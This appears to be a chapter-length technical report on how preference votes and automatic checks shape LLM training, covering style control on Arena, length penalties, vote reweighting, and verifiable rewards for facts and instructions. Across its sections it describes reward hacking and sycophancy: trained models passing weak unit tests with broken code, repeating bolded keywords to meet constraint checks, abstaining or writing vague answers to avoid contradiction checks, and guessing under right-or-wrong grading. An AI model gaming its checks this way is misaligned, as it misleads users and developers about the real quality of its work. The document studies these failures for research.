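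GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and one option, "Nerdy", gave it hidden instructions to be playful and not take itself too seriously. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

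The instructions alone did not explain why the habit grew from model to model. OpenAI compared answers the model had written to the same task during training, some with the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

This shows which reward was involved, but not whether it favored the words themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method could separate the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness by changing only the creature in a metaphor and scoring the answer again. The 76.2% figure also doesn't show how large the advantage was.

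OpenAI gave this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change made for one can affect the rest. The formula for the best policy leaves this out. It gives each prompt its own set of probabilities, so a reward for Nerdy answers would leave all others unchanged. During training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Answers without the instructions still mentioned goblins far less often, because they had started from a much lower rate.

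The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often use a model's own answers for later training, and OpenAI found many answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. A model trained on such answers mentions these creatures more often, and some of its answers may then be used for training too. Other overused creatures in the data included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

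OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid them. Removing a reward therefore doesn't undo a habit that models have already learned or that remains in the data.

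OpenAI hasn't reported how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from the reused examples. Measuring that would require training a second copy without them. The case shows that a style can spread well beyond the answers that earned the reward, but it isn't evidence of what voters like, since OpenAI designed this reward to encourage a particular personality. If a model learned from votes to give long or confident answers, that style could spread in the same way. It would be harder to trace, because answers can be long or confident for many good reasons.

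### What would have caught them earlier

The switch in the Maverick case was the simplest problem to check for. Anyone could download the released model on April 5, so Arena could have tested it before the tuned version's score appeared under the same name. Checking whether the tuned version was also less accurate would have required giving both versions the same questions with known answers. Outsiders did not have the tuned version's weights, and Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." Only Meta could have made this comparison at the time.

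OpenAI needed to test GPT-4o for sycophancy, a fault it already knew about. One simple test is to ask a model the same factual question twice, with the user claiming opposite answers, and count how often the model agrees with both. The result doesn't depend on whether users enjoy the answers, so it is an external quality signal for this kind of agreement, though the test would miss flattery about a poem or a business plan. The result must also be able to stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to the judgment of its hands-on testers. Their unease was also an impression, but they were comparing the model's behavior with written standards, not rating how much they enjoyed the conversation.

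A developer would not have thought to test for the word "goblin", but it could compare how often every word appears in an old and a new model's answers to the same prompts. Suppose "goblin" appears once in 10,000 answers before a release and, after a 175% rise, 2.75 times in 10,000. About 100,000 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect the change. Comparing 50,000 words at once would require a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and about 400,000 answers from each model. Comparing high- and low-scoring answers in the same way during training could reveal the cause before a release.

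Such a comparison finds changes but doesn't show which of them are faults. A new model may use a word more often because it explains a subject better. When OpenAI searched its training data for overused creature words, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

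## Correcting for style within the preference data

A developer who knows that voters favor long, heavily formatted answers can keep the votes and try to subtract the effect of style. This costs little because it needs no experts, fact-checkers or new votes. Arena began doing this for its rankings in 2024, and researchers have tried many versions in training.

### Arena's style control

In August 2024, people who followed Arena wondered why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* responded by adding four surface features to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

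P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two models' scores. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the value of that difference in logits. The votes determine all the scores and all the γs together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the scores. For length, z is a rescaled version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

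The value depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. Comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33, as does comparing 1,000 tokens with 500, but comparing 520 with 500 gives only 0.02.

The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of answer length because the length of the model's answers varies from battle to battle. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual against the same opponent, the length coefficient γ goes up. The regression then attributes some of the wins of a model that always writes long answers to length rather than strength.

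Length had a coefficient (γ) of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, slightly more than the gap between first and 22nd place in late November 2026. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, γ for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers with lists were longer.

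The table shows how the adjustment changed some of the overall ranks. Models whose scores are too close to separate can share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
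| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models shared sixth place before the adjustment and were up to 14 places apart after it. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own figures the model stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

The adjusted ranking better matched the common impression that Arena underrated Claude. However, LMSYS did not compare either ranking with a measure of accuracy, so the result shows how much style affected the ranks but not whether the adjusted ranking is a better guide to accuracy.

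LMSYS planned to extend the adjustment to every category of prompt, and Arena used it in April 2025 to re-rank the tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang on Arena's current site, gives the same formula and warnings about its limits.

### Padding and completeness

The regression can only subtract the effects of features that someone has measured. If voters like a friendly tone, emoji or flattery, and these go unmeasured, they still raise the model's score. This may be one reason the tuned Maverick still ranked so high after the adjustment. The regression also subtracts the same average preference from everyone's votes, although many users dislike formatting that others enjoy.

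Even for the features it measures, the correction may not remove the whole effect. AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model picks the better of two answers, corrects for length in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on whether it was told to write longer or shorter answers.

A harder problem is that length sometimes reflects real quality. Suppose a model covers more of what users ask about and needs more words to do so. Voters might prefer its answers because they are complete or because they look impressive. Both explanations can produce the same votes and word counts. The regression would then estimate the same γ and deduct the same number of points from the model in either case, even though the deduction is fair only if the extra words were padding.

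LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. It said it hoped to run randomized trials. Researchers could add empty sentences to some answers and useful detail to others, then compare the votes. This would separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, which ordinary votes can't do.

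Studies that Lamparth and colleagues review suggest that part of the preference for length is justified. Hu and colleagues (2025) found that reward model scores rise with length when the extra words carry information. Bu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of removing the effect of length from a reward model. Both made it less accurate overall at predicting people's choices and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A policy trained using one of these methods, which balanced the training data, gave answers averaging 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged these answers worse 45% of the time and better 25% of the time.

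Bu and colleagues got a better result when they let the weight on length depend on the prompt. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the corrected policy beat the uncorrected one 37% to 28%, with shorter answers (228 tokens against 261). This was a single training run with an AI judge, but it makes sense that an answer about treating a burn should be allowed more length than one naming a capital city.

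### A length penalty that made answers worse

Style control changes a ranking but leaves the models as they are. The closest equivalent in training is to charge the policy for every token it writes. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the policy write several answers to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was

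reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8. When λ is 8, an answer must score 8 points higher to tie with one that is 100 tokens shorter. They trained four policies at each setting from different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

Each policy then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which have known answers but no answer options. For the trivia questions, it also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

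| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

During training with the strong penalty, the policy became much less accurate on open questions, slightly more confident, and worse at indicating which of its answers to trust. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems and called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not cause them, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible.

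Lamparth and colleagues describe this as reward bias substitution, in which the pressure to write long answers became pressure to sound confident. The figures are stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Fifteen of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward for confidence had more influence on the penalized policies, or whether these policies declined to answer more often.

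The penalty also seems to have been too strong for the problem. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256. The milder penalty returned answers to about their original average length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence at that setting were near the limit of what chance could explain. The clear damage came when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The size of that damage is uncertain because the plausible range for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, and the experiment covered only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

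### How correcting one feature changes others

A length penalty makes short answers more likely, along with other traits common in short answers. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so the penalty can favor answers that omit it. Reward models also already score hedged answers lower.

Agreement with the user may spread in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy abandoned an answer when the user questioned it.

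The researchers sort the possible results of a correction by whether the true quality of the policy's answers changes and whether any surface feature changes other than the one the developer targeted.

| True quality | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
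| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A correction can also move from one cell to another when the developer estimates the bias from different data, such as an AI judge's choices instead of people's. The researchers treat this as a separate kind of failure.

Developers usually evaluate a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, as RM-Bench does. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from such a set always shows whether a bias is gone or has instead moved to another feature or been overcorrected. Their proof uses a hypothetical reward model that adds up an answer's length, a second surface feature (say, confidence) and its true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. The three properties are unrelated in the fixed test set, so the correction appears to work perfectly.

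What happens in training depends on how the properties go together in the starting policy's answers. When the correction removes the reward for length, the average of each other property changes by

change = −(correlation with length) / β

measured in standard deviations. If confident answers tend to be short, the correlation is negative and confidence rises. The table shows four starting policies, with β = 1.

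| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row. Every score on the test set is therefore the same too, even one that uses the true quality of each answer. (The researchers count any change in another surface feature as a side effect or substitution, and in their own version of this example the second feature falls. The table reverses that sign to show a bias that grows, and the proof works either way.)

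The proof rules out a guarantee, but fixed test sets can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. There is also an exception when the test answers come from the starting policy. A developer can then multiply the weight of each answer by exp(reward/β), the factor in the formula for the best policy, and estimate the outcome without training. The estimate is unreliable if the trained policy would favor answers that are rare in the sample.

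### What published corrections have shown

Lamparth and colleagues tried two published corrections on five reward models. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the best one before and after the correction.

The first method, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve that predicts reward from length across all the answers, then subtracts the predicted reward from each answer's actual reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-64 compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three reward models that had favored longer answers now favored shorter ones.

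The two figures can differ because some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores. This correlates length with score across prompts, even if the reward model ignores length when it compares two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the curve then adds a penalty where there was nothing to correct. The practical harm was mostly small. On school math problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with AllenAI's reward model and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four.

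The second method removes a pattern linked to length from the reward model's internal calculations. It weakened the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts for all five reward models. For four of them, an AI judge preferred the newly chosen answers to the old ones between 51.5% and 54.4% of the time, after adjusting for length. For the fifth, the judge preferred the new answers only 46.2% of the time. Lamparth and Fein had helped to develop this method, so they were comparing their own work with a competitor's.

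They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, answers got worse in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-64 experiment. Another twelve reported better answers from the trained or optimized policy. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere.

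The standard behind this last finding is demanding, since it requires a check of every surface feature that might have changed, so missing it doesn't mean that a correction failed. The twelve works with better answers are still evidence that corrections can help. For example, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 19% to 37%. But none of the 30 works measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers, so none could have detected a change like the one in the length-penalty experiment.

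Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the policy's own outputs. The developer runs best-of-n or a short training run with both the original and the corrected reward model, using at least two starting policies from different model families. The developer then compares the answers for correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy. The developer should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the rewards, because a wider spread has the same effect as a smaller β. If quality falls, trying weaker versions of the correction can show whether it was too strong or removed something valuable.

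The researchers prove that this kind of measurement is enough to identify the result. This is almost true by definition, because the classes in their table depend on the same measurements. The measurement can only rule out side effects on features the developer chose to measure, and it assumes that the developer can measure true quality. In the length-penalty experiment, the known answers in TriviaQA revealed the problem, so a proper test of a style correction already requires an external quality signal.

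### Changing how much each vote counts

Wang and colleagues corrected the training data instead of the reward, using a method called patterning that gives each vote its own weight. They first trained a reward model in the ordinary way on 74,508 pairs of answers. They then made many small random changes to its parameters, staying close to the original and favoring versions that still fitted the training data well.

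For each of these nearby versions, they recorded the loss on individual training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons in RM-Bench. If the versions that fit a particular pair better also tend to do better on Hard, then giving that pair more weight should improve Hard. The researchers chose a target, which was a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard, and calculated the smallest set of changes that should produce it:

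weight of a pair = 1 + α × calculated change

Here α sets the strength of the correction. About 5% of pairs had negative weights. For these, the researchers swapped the winner and the loser, so the new reward model learned the opposite of the recorded preference.

They aimed for worse results on Easy because a reward model can get many of those comparisons right just by favoring the more elaborate style.

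The weights had a modest correlation of −0.23 with how much longer the winning answer was. To test whether length alone could explain the effect, the researchers trained another reward model with weights based only on the difference in length. The table compares single training runs, whose gains differ slightly from the five-run averages. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
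|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% (−13.6) | 68.7% (−1.3) | 54.3% (+12.2) | 72.5% (−1.5) |
| Length only | 46.3% (−41.3) | 66.7% (−3.3) | 72.0% (+30.0) | 64.6% (−9.4) |

The length-only version scores by far the best on Hard, but it does so by reversing the bias, and it does worse than chance when the correct answer is the more elaborate one. Patterning reduced the gap between Easy and Hard from about 46 points to 20 without reversing the bias. The comparison is not quite fair to the length-only version, though, because Wang and colleagues set its strength by a rule based on the patterning weights and did not tune it, and a weaker correction might have done better.

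Patterning had a serious side effect on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer, and a useful answer is usually longer than a refusal. When the useful answer also had the more elaborate style, the reward model's accuracy fell from 96% to 52%, averaged over five runs. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer beat a refusal less than half as long. Patterning gave these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. Resetting the weights of these pairs to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and preserved the gain on Hard.

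A target with separate goals for each subject almost eliminated this side effect. It raised Hard by 10.2 points and lowered Easy by 5.6, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. Calculating the original weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs, but they could be reused for smaller and larger models from the same family, where they also worked well. They helped a Llama model only slightly. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy, so the corrected reward's effect on a policy is unknown.

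### What remains after removing style

Patterning raised the reward model's accuracy on Hard from 30% to 66% for everyday chat questions, but left it at 29% for programming. When both answers had the same style, so that the model had to judge them on content, accuracy barely changed in programming (52.2% to 52.9%) and fell in mathematics (60.6% to 58.4%). Removing the distraction of style helped where the model could already tell which answer was right. It didn't help with code, where the model was close to guessing even without differences in style.

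Votes have the same limit. In the earlier calculation from Arena votes, a policy trained with a β of 0.1 gave the longer, flawed answer 72% of the time and the corrected answer 27%. If a developer could remove the reward for length completely and change nothing else, the policy would give the corrected answer 90% of the time.

That is a large gain from votes the developer already has, but it depends on enough voters having noticed the error. If they can't tell the two versions apart, both earn the same reward once the effect of style is removed, and the policy keeps giving both equally often. In the cake-pan case, removing the reward for bold type and an assured tone could at best stop the false answer from winning because of its style. The correct answer would gain an advantage only from voters who knew, or worked out, that the rectangular pan holds almost twice as much.

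## Automatic checks of facts, instructions and confidence

Automatic checks can find some errors that voters miss and that removing the effect of style can't expose. A computer can compare a number with a known answer, run a program, look up a claim or count words. These checks often take so little computation that developers can run them on every answer a model writes during training and use them to reward the model as well as to test it.

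### Known answers, unit tests and proofs

A verifiable reward is a training reward that comes from a check with a definite result. In its simplest form,

reward = 1 if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it doesn't

For a math problem or trivia question, an automatic check compares the answer with a known one. For a program, it runs unit tests. For a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones.

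*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. An answer earned the reward if it exactly matched the known one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, even though two-thirds of the examples were missing one or both of the necessary paragraphs. A separate run on 15,000 math problems raised math accuracy from 56.1% to 72.9%. The HotpotQA training barely improved performance on six other sets of questions, where average accuracy rose from 53.3% to 53.9%.

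Verifiable rewards suit mathematics, programming, formal proofs, logic puzzles and questions with short answers, but not biographies, which may contain dozens of claims and have no single correct wording. Training on the first kind of task may not help with the second. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with the related DeepSeek-V3. In long factual answers, web searches supported 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's. The researchers suspect that such training concentrates on math and code and neglects facts, but they did not test this.

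Whenever the check is narrower than the task, a model can earn the reward without doing the task properly. For example, when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests, it wrote programs that failed many harder ones. Adding tests narrows the gap but can't cover every input. A proof checker covers every case, but only for the formal statement it receives. If someone mistranslates the problem into Lean, a valid proof may not answer the original question.

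A model trained on questions with known answers can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a method in which a language model checks each sentence of the reasoning against the evidence. The model being trained is rewarded for supported sentences as well as for a correct final answer.

### Checking claims against web pages

VeriScore is a common way to check a long answer. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search engine looks for evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, its precision is F/T.

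A reward for precision alone favors short answers. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right about one fact and a 60% chance on each of nine others. Stating only the first gives an expected precision of 95%, while stating all ten gives 63.5%, even though the longer answer contains about six correct facts instead of one.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a reward with three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the starting model's answer, otherwise 0)

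The first term is a slightly modified version of precision, the second rewards detail, and the third depends on a language model's judgment of which answer is better overall. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count.

The 1 added to T is there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also makes very short answers less rewarding. A single correct claim earns only 1/2, while ten correct claims earn 10/11. In the example above, stating all ten facts now earns more on average (0.58) than stating one (0.48).

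They trained Llama 3.1 8B, first on its own most precise answers and then with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts. To make the training practical, they cut the time needed to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
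|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The number of supported claims rose with the precision term alone, perhaps because of the added 1. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims. The main problem was relevance, because the model achieved these gains partly by including true but irrelevant general facts. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The overall-quality term mostly solved this problem,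 unless the weight on detail was high.

The evidence for improved accuracy comes from the same kind of automatic check that provided the reward. The researchers trained with their own faster version of VeriScore and used the original for the final evaluation, which gives some protection against a model that has learned the quirks of one checker. They did not have people verify the claims, which they say would cost about $4 per answer.

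### Penalizing any contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward that doesn't count claims. They collected web pages for each training prompt in advance. When the model answered, a search program picked the most relevant passages, and a language model compared them with the whole answer. The reward was 0 if this comparison found any contradiction and 1 if it found none.

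The table compares this with other rewards for the same model, Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval's AI judge gives a rough measure of overall quality.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Language model's rating of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

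Training on a language model's ratings of overall quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Two rewards based on retrieved evidence greatly reduced errors.

The researchers conclude that a yes-or-no reward is harder to exploit than a graded one. However, the VeriScore reward in this comparison had no term for relevance or overall quality, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also found that answers got worse without one. The table therefore doesn't show that the yes-or-no reward is better than a graded reward with that term. A further test is more persuasive, because the trained model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles when the same checker rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes or no.

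The model produced fewer claims, but most of those it dropped were wrong. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, it learned to say "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and so earns a reward of 1. Answering earns p on average, where p is the chance of being right, so abstaining never earns less than answering. Only the KL penalty keeps the model from abstaining on everything. If the model can't tell which of its possible answers is right, the best policy multiplies the odds of abstaining by about

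exp((1 − p) / β)

If the starting model abstains 1% of the time and β is 0.1, abstention rises to about 3% on questions it has a 90% chance of getting right and to about 97% on questions it has a 20% chance of getting right.

The trained model abstained selectively, as this calculation predicts. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

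When the KL penalty was too small, the model wrote short, uninformative answers that made few claims that could be contradicted. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this in one comparison. The researchers also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which may partly explain why those abilities held up.

An answer can also earn this reward if its claims are too obscure for any retrieved page to mention. The model doesn't seem to have relied on this much, since the share of unsupported claims fell in an evaluation that required evidence for each claim.

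*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) protects answer quality by adding a preference reward model, a format check and a length penalty to its factuality reward. The strength of the length penalty needs to be chosen carefully, because a strong one made answers less accurate and slightly more confident in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

### Checking instructions with code

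Many requests include conditions that a short program can test, such as a word limit or a required keyword. IFEval, a popular benchmark, covers 25 kinds of such constraints, and by 2025 even some small models scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new kinds of constraints. One requires an answer to contain twice as many statements as questions. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, so high scores on IFEval partly reflected practice on its constraints.

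The researchers then used constraint checks as a reward for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They combined the IFEval constraints with 29 new kinds, none of which appears in IFBench, and put several in one prompt. Each constraint that an answer met added to its reward.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on constraints | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
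| Constraint checks | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Constraint checks and a preference reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

The model became much better at meeting constraints, including kinds it was not trained on, but the drop in its AlpacaEval score suggests that its answers became less useful. One prompt was a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its price to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, several highlighted passages and keywords such as "interview" and "shoulder". The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over instead of solving the problem.

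To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences. With V as the reward from the constraint checks and S as the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

If one constraint is worth 1 point, a good answer that meets it earns 2 points, a poor answer that meets it earns 0.5, and an answer that misses it earns 0. The threshold also limits the influence of surface features, because a longer or more heavily formatted answer earns nothing extra once S is above 7.

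This recovered most of the drop on AlpacaEval but lost about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. The constraint-only model may have gained some of its extra points with answers that nobody would want. The formula still scores a useless answer that meets the constraint higher than a helpful one that narrowly misses it.

### Checklists made from the prompt

Code can count words, but it can't easily tell whether an answer suits a nervous beginner. Checklists extend instruction checks to requests that code can't easily verify. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a large Qwen model to write a checklist for each of 130,000 real prompts. The model received answers of varying quality from smaller models, then listed the ways an answer could fail and weighted each item from 0 to 100.

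The same large model rated the answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 ratings per item to reduce noise. If code could test an item exactly, they also ran a program that gave 0 or 100 and averaged its result with the model's rating. An answer that broke a word limit could therefore still get 50 points for that item if the model wrongly gave it 100.

The researchers then preferred whichever of two answers had the higher weighted average across all items. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with DPO. On InFoBench, a test with many detailed requirements, the share of requirements met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the same judge gave an overall score without a checklist, the share fell to 76.1%, which is good evidence that splitting the judgment into specific questions helped. Training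 with a Skywork reward model worked nearly as well on InFoBench, at 82.0%, and clearly better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, but it lowered results on two other tests of instruction following.

In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a maximum-weight item to every checklist to test whether the answer addressed the request directly, stayed on topic and had a suitable tone.

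### Adding checks to a preference reward

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, combined fact checks, instruction checks and preferences in one reward:

r = λ × preference score + sum of (weight × check result)

A language model first selects which checks apply to the prompt. The fact check covers only claims on which two answers differ, which saves many searches. The instruction check writes a small program for each constraint and runs it. The researchers set every weight to 1.

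The preference model alone averaged 56.5% on pairs in which one answer was more accurate or followed the instructions better, and adding the checks raised this to 72.5%. On the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2%. Replacing the checks with a plain score from the same language model removed almost all the gain on RM-Bench, so the improvement came from the checking procedure and not merely from adding another model's judgment.

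By default, the fact check relied on the checking model's internal knowledge. Adding a web search lowered the overall score to 70.3%, perhaps because some retrieved pages were irrelevant.

The researchers also used the combined reward to choose the winning and losing answers for DPO. The table compares this with DPO training on the preference model's choices alone. In both cases, the model being trained generated the answers.

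| Source of the training choices | TriviaQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8% | 43.3% |
| Preference model | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| Preference model and checks | 55.3% | 58.2% |

Preference training alone made the model less accurate on trivia. Adding the checks brought accuracy back to about its original level and improved instruction following more than preference training alone did. Conversation quality scores were about the same with or without the checks.

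Adding the terms together has a weakness, because a high preference score can make up for a failed fact check. With Pyatkin and colleagues' rule, the preference score can't make up for failing every check.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A wrong answer does less harm if the model marks it as uncertain. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct.

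Verifiable rewards can damage calibration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

The researchers attribute this behavior partly to grading. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know".

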